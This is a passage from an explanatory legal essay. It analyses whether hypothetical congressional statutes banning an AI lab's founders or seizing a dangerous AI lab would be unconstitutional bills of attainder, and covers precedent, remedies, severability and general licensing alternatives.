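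A ban that covered only the founders would suggest that Congress chose them because it blamed them, or because they were famous. The government's best argument for the ban is that the founders know how to build the dangerous system, so buying the lab might accomplish nothing if they could start another one. But many of the lab's engineers would know as much, some would know more about the technical details, and the ban would leave them free to join a rival.

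The ban would also keep the founders from a lot of harmless work, such as using AI to read medical scans or even studying how to make AI safer. Congress could protect what it had bought by paying the founders not to compete for a few years, or by forbidding them to use the lab's secrets. It could also require anyone who trains a very large model to get a license. These measures would deal with most of the danger, so a lifetime ban would be hard to explain.

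The clause has never protected only political dissenters. The government might point out that Lovett and Brown were targeted for their politics, while the founders would be targeted for their expertise. That difference is real, but Foretich won in a case that had nothing to do with politics. If Congress banned the founders partly for criticizing the government's AI policy, they would also have a free speech claim.

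A general rule would be much safer from a bill of attainder challenge. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reported that the superintelligence bill would include ten-year industry bans for individual employees and 20-year prison sentences for the worst offenders. Those penalties are harsher in some respects than a ban on a few founders. But if the government first had to prove in court that a particular person had broken the law, Congress would only be writing the rule, and anyone who lost a career would have had a trial, unlike Lovett.

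### What a victory would give the lab

If a court held that one of these statutes was a bill of attainder, it would declare the law void and order officials not to enforce it. The government would have to return the shares or the weights. But by the time of a final judgment, the lab's best engineers might have left and its customers might have moved to a rival. The lab would therefore first ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that keeps things as they are while the case continues.

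Recovering money for the interim would be harder. The attainder clause limits Congress but, unlike the Fifth Amendment, does not provide for compensation. Lovett and his colleagues recovered their wages because they had already done the work. A lab would probably have to argue that the government had temporarily taken its property, and there is some precedent for that. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the government, which had taken over a laundry for the Army during the Second World War, also had to pay for any temporary loss in the value of the laundry's customer routes. But estimating an AI lab's losses from a year's absence would be far more difficult, and a court might doubt whether a seizure under a void law counts as a taking.

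A court might strike down only part of the statute. Courts generally keep the valid parts of a law if those parts can work alone and Congress would still have wanted them. In *Brown*, the Court struck down the rule against Communist union officers, but the same act's bar on people convicted of crimes such as bribery and embezzlement survived. A court could easily remove the ban on the founders in the same way, leaving the government with the company it had paid for and the founders free to start another lab. The government could argue that Congress would never have bought the company without the ban, but if the court agreed, the whole statute might fall.

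The confiscation statute would be harder to save. The owners would still get nothing if a judge deleted the finding of recklessness, and she could not add a purchase scheme that Congress had rejected. Unless she could read the law as letting the owners sue for compensation, she would probably strike down the entire transfer, as the Second Circuit did with the charge on Con Ed.

If a court struck down the seizure as a bill of attainder, prosecutors could still charge the lab with a crime and regulators could still use their ordinary powers, because the ruling would not declare the lab safe or innocent. Congress could also pass a new law that compensated the owners, or one that set a general standard for dangerous AI and let an agency decide, after a hearing, which labs met it. The Supreme Court upheld the second approach in the Communist Party's registration case, although registering with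 the government is a much lighter burden than losing a company.

The new standard would have to be general. If Congress based it on last year's accident and a revenue figure that only one lab had reached, a judge would probably treat it as naming that lab. A test based on what a model can do would be better, even if only one model failed it on the day the law passed, because other labs' models might fail it later and the first lab could change its model to pass. A judge might still consider why Congress had passed the earlier law, and the sponsors' old speeches would remain in the record.

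Members of Congress who wanted to take over one unpopular lab might also be less willing to pass a general law that could reach its rivals, especially if the government had to pay for all of them. At its hearing under a general law, the lab could make the government prove that the lab's model was dangerous, and it might keep its business if the evidence was poor.
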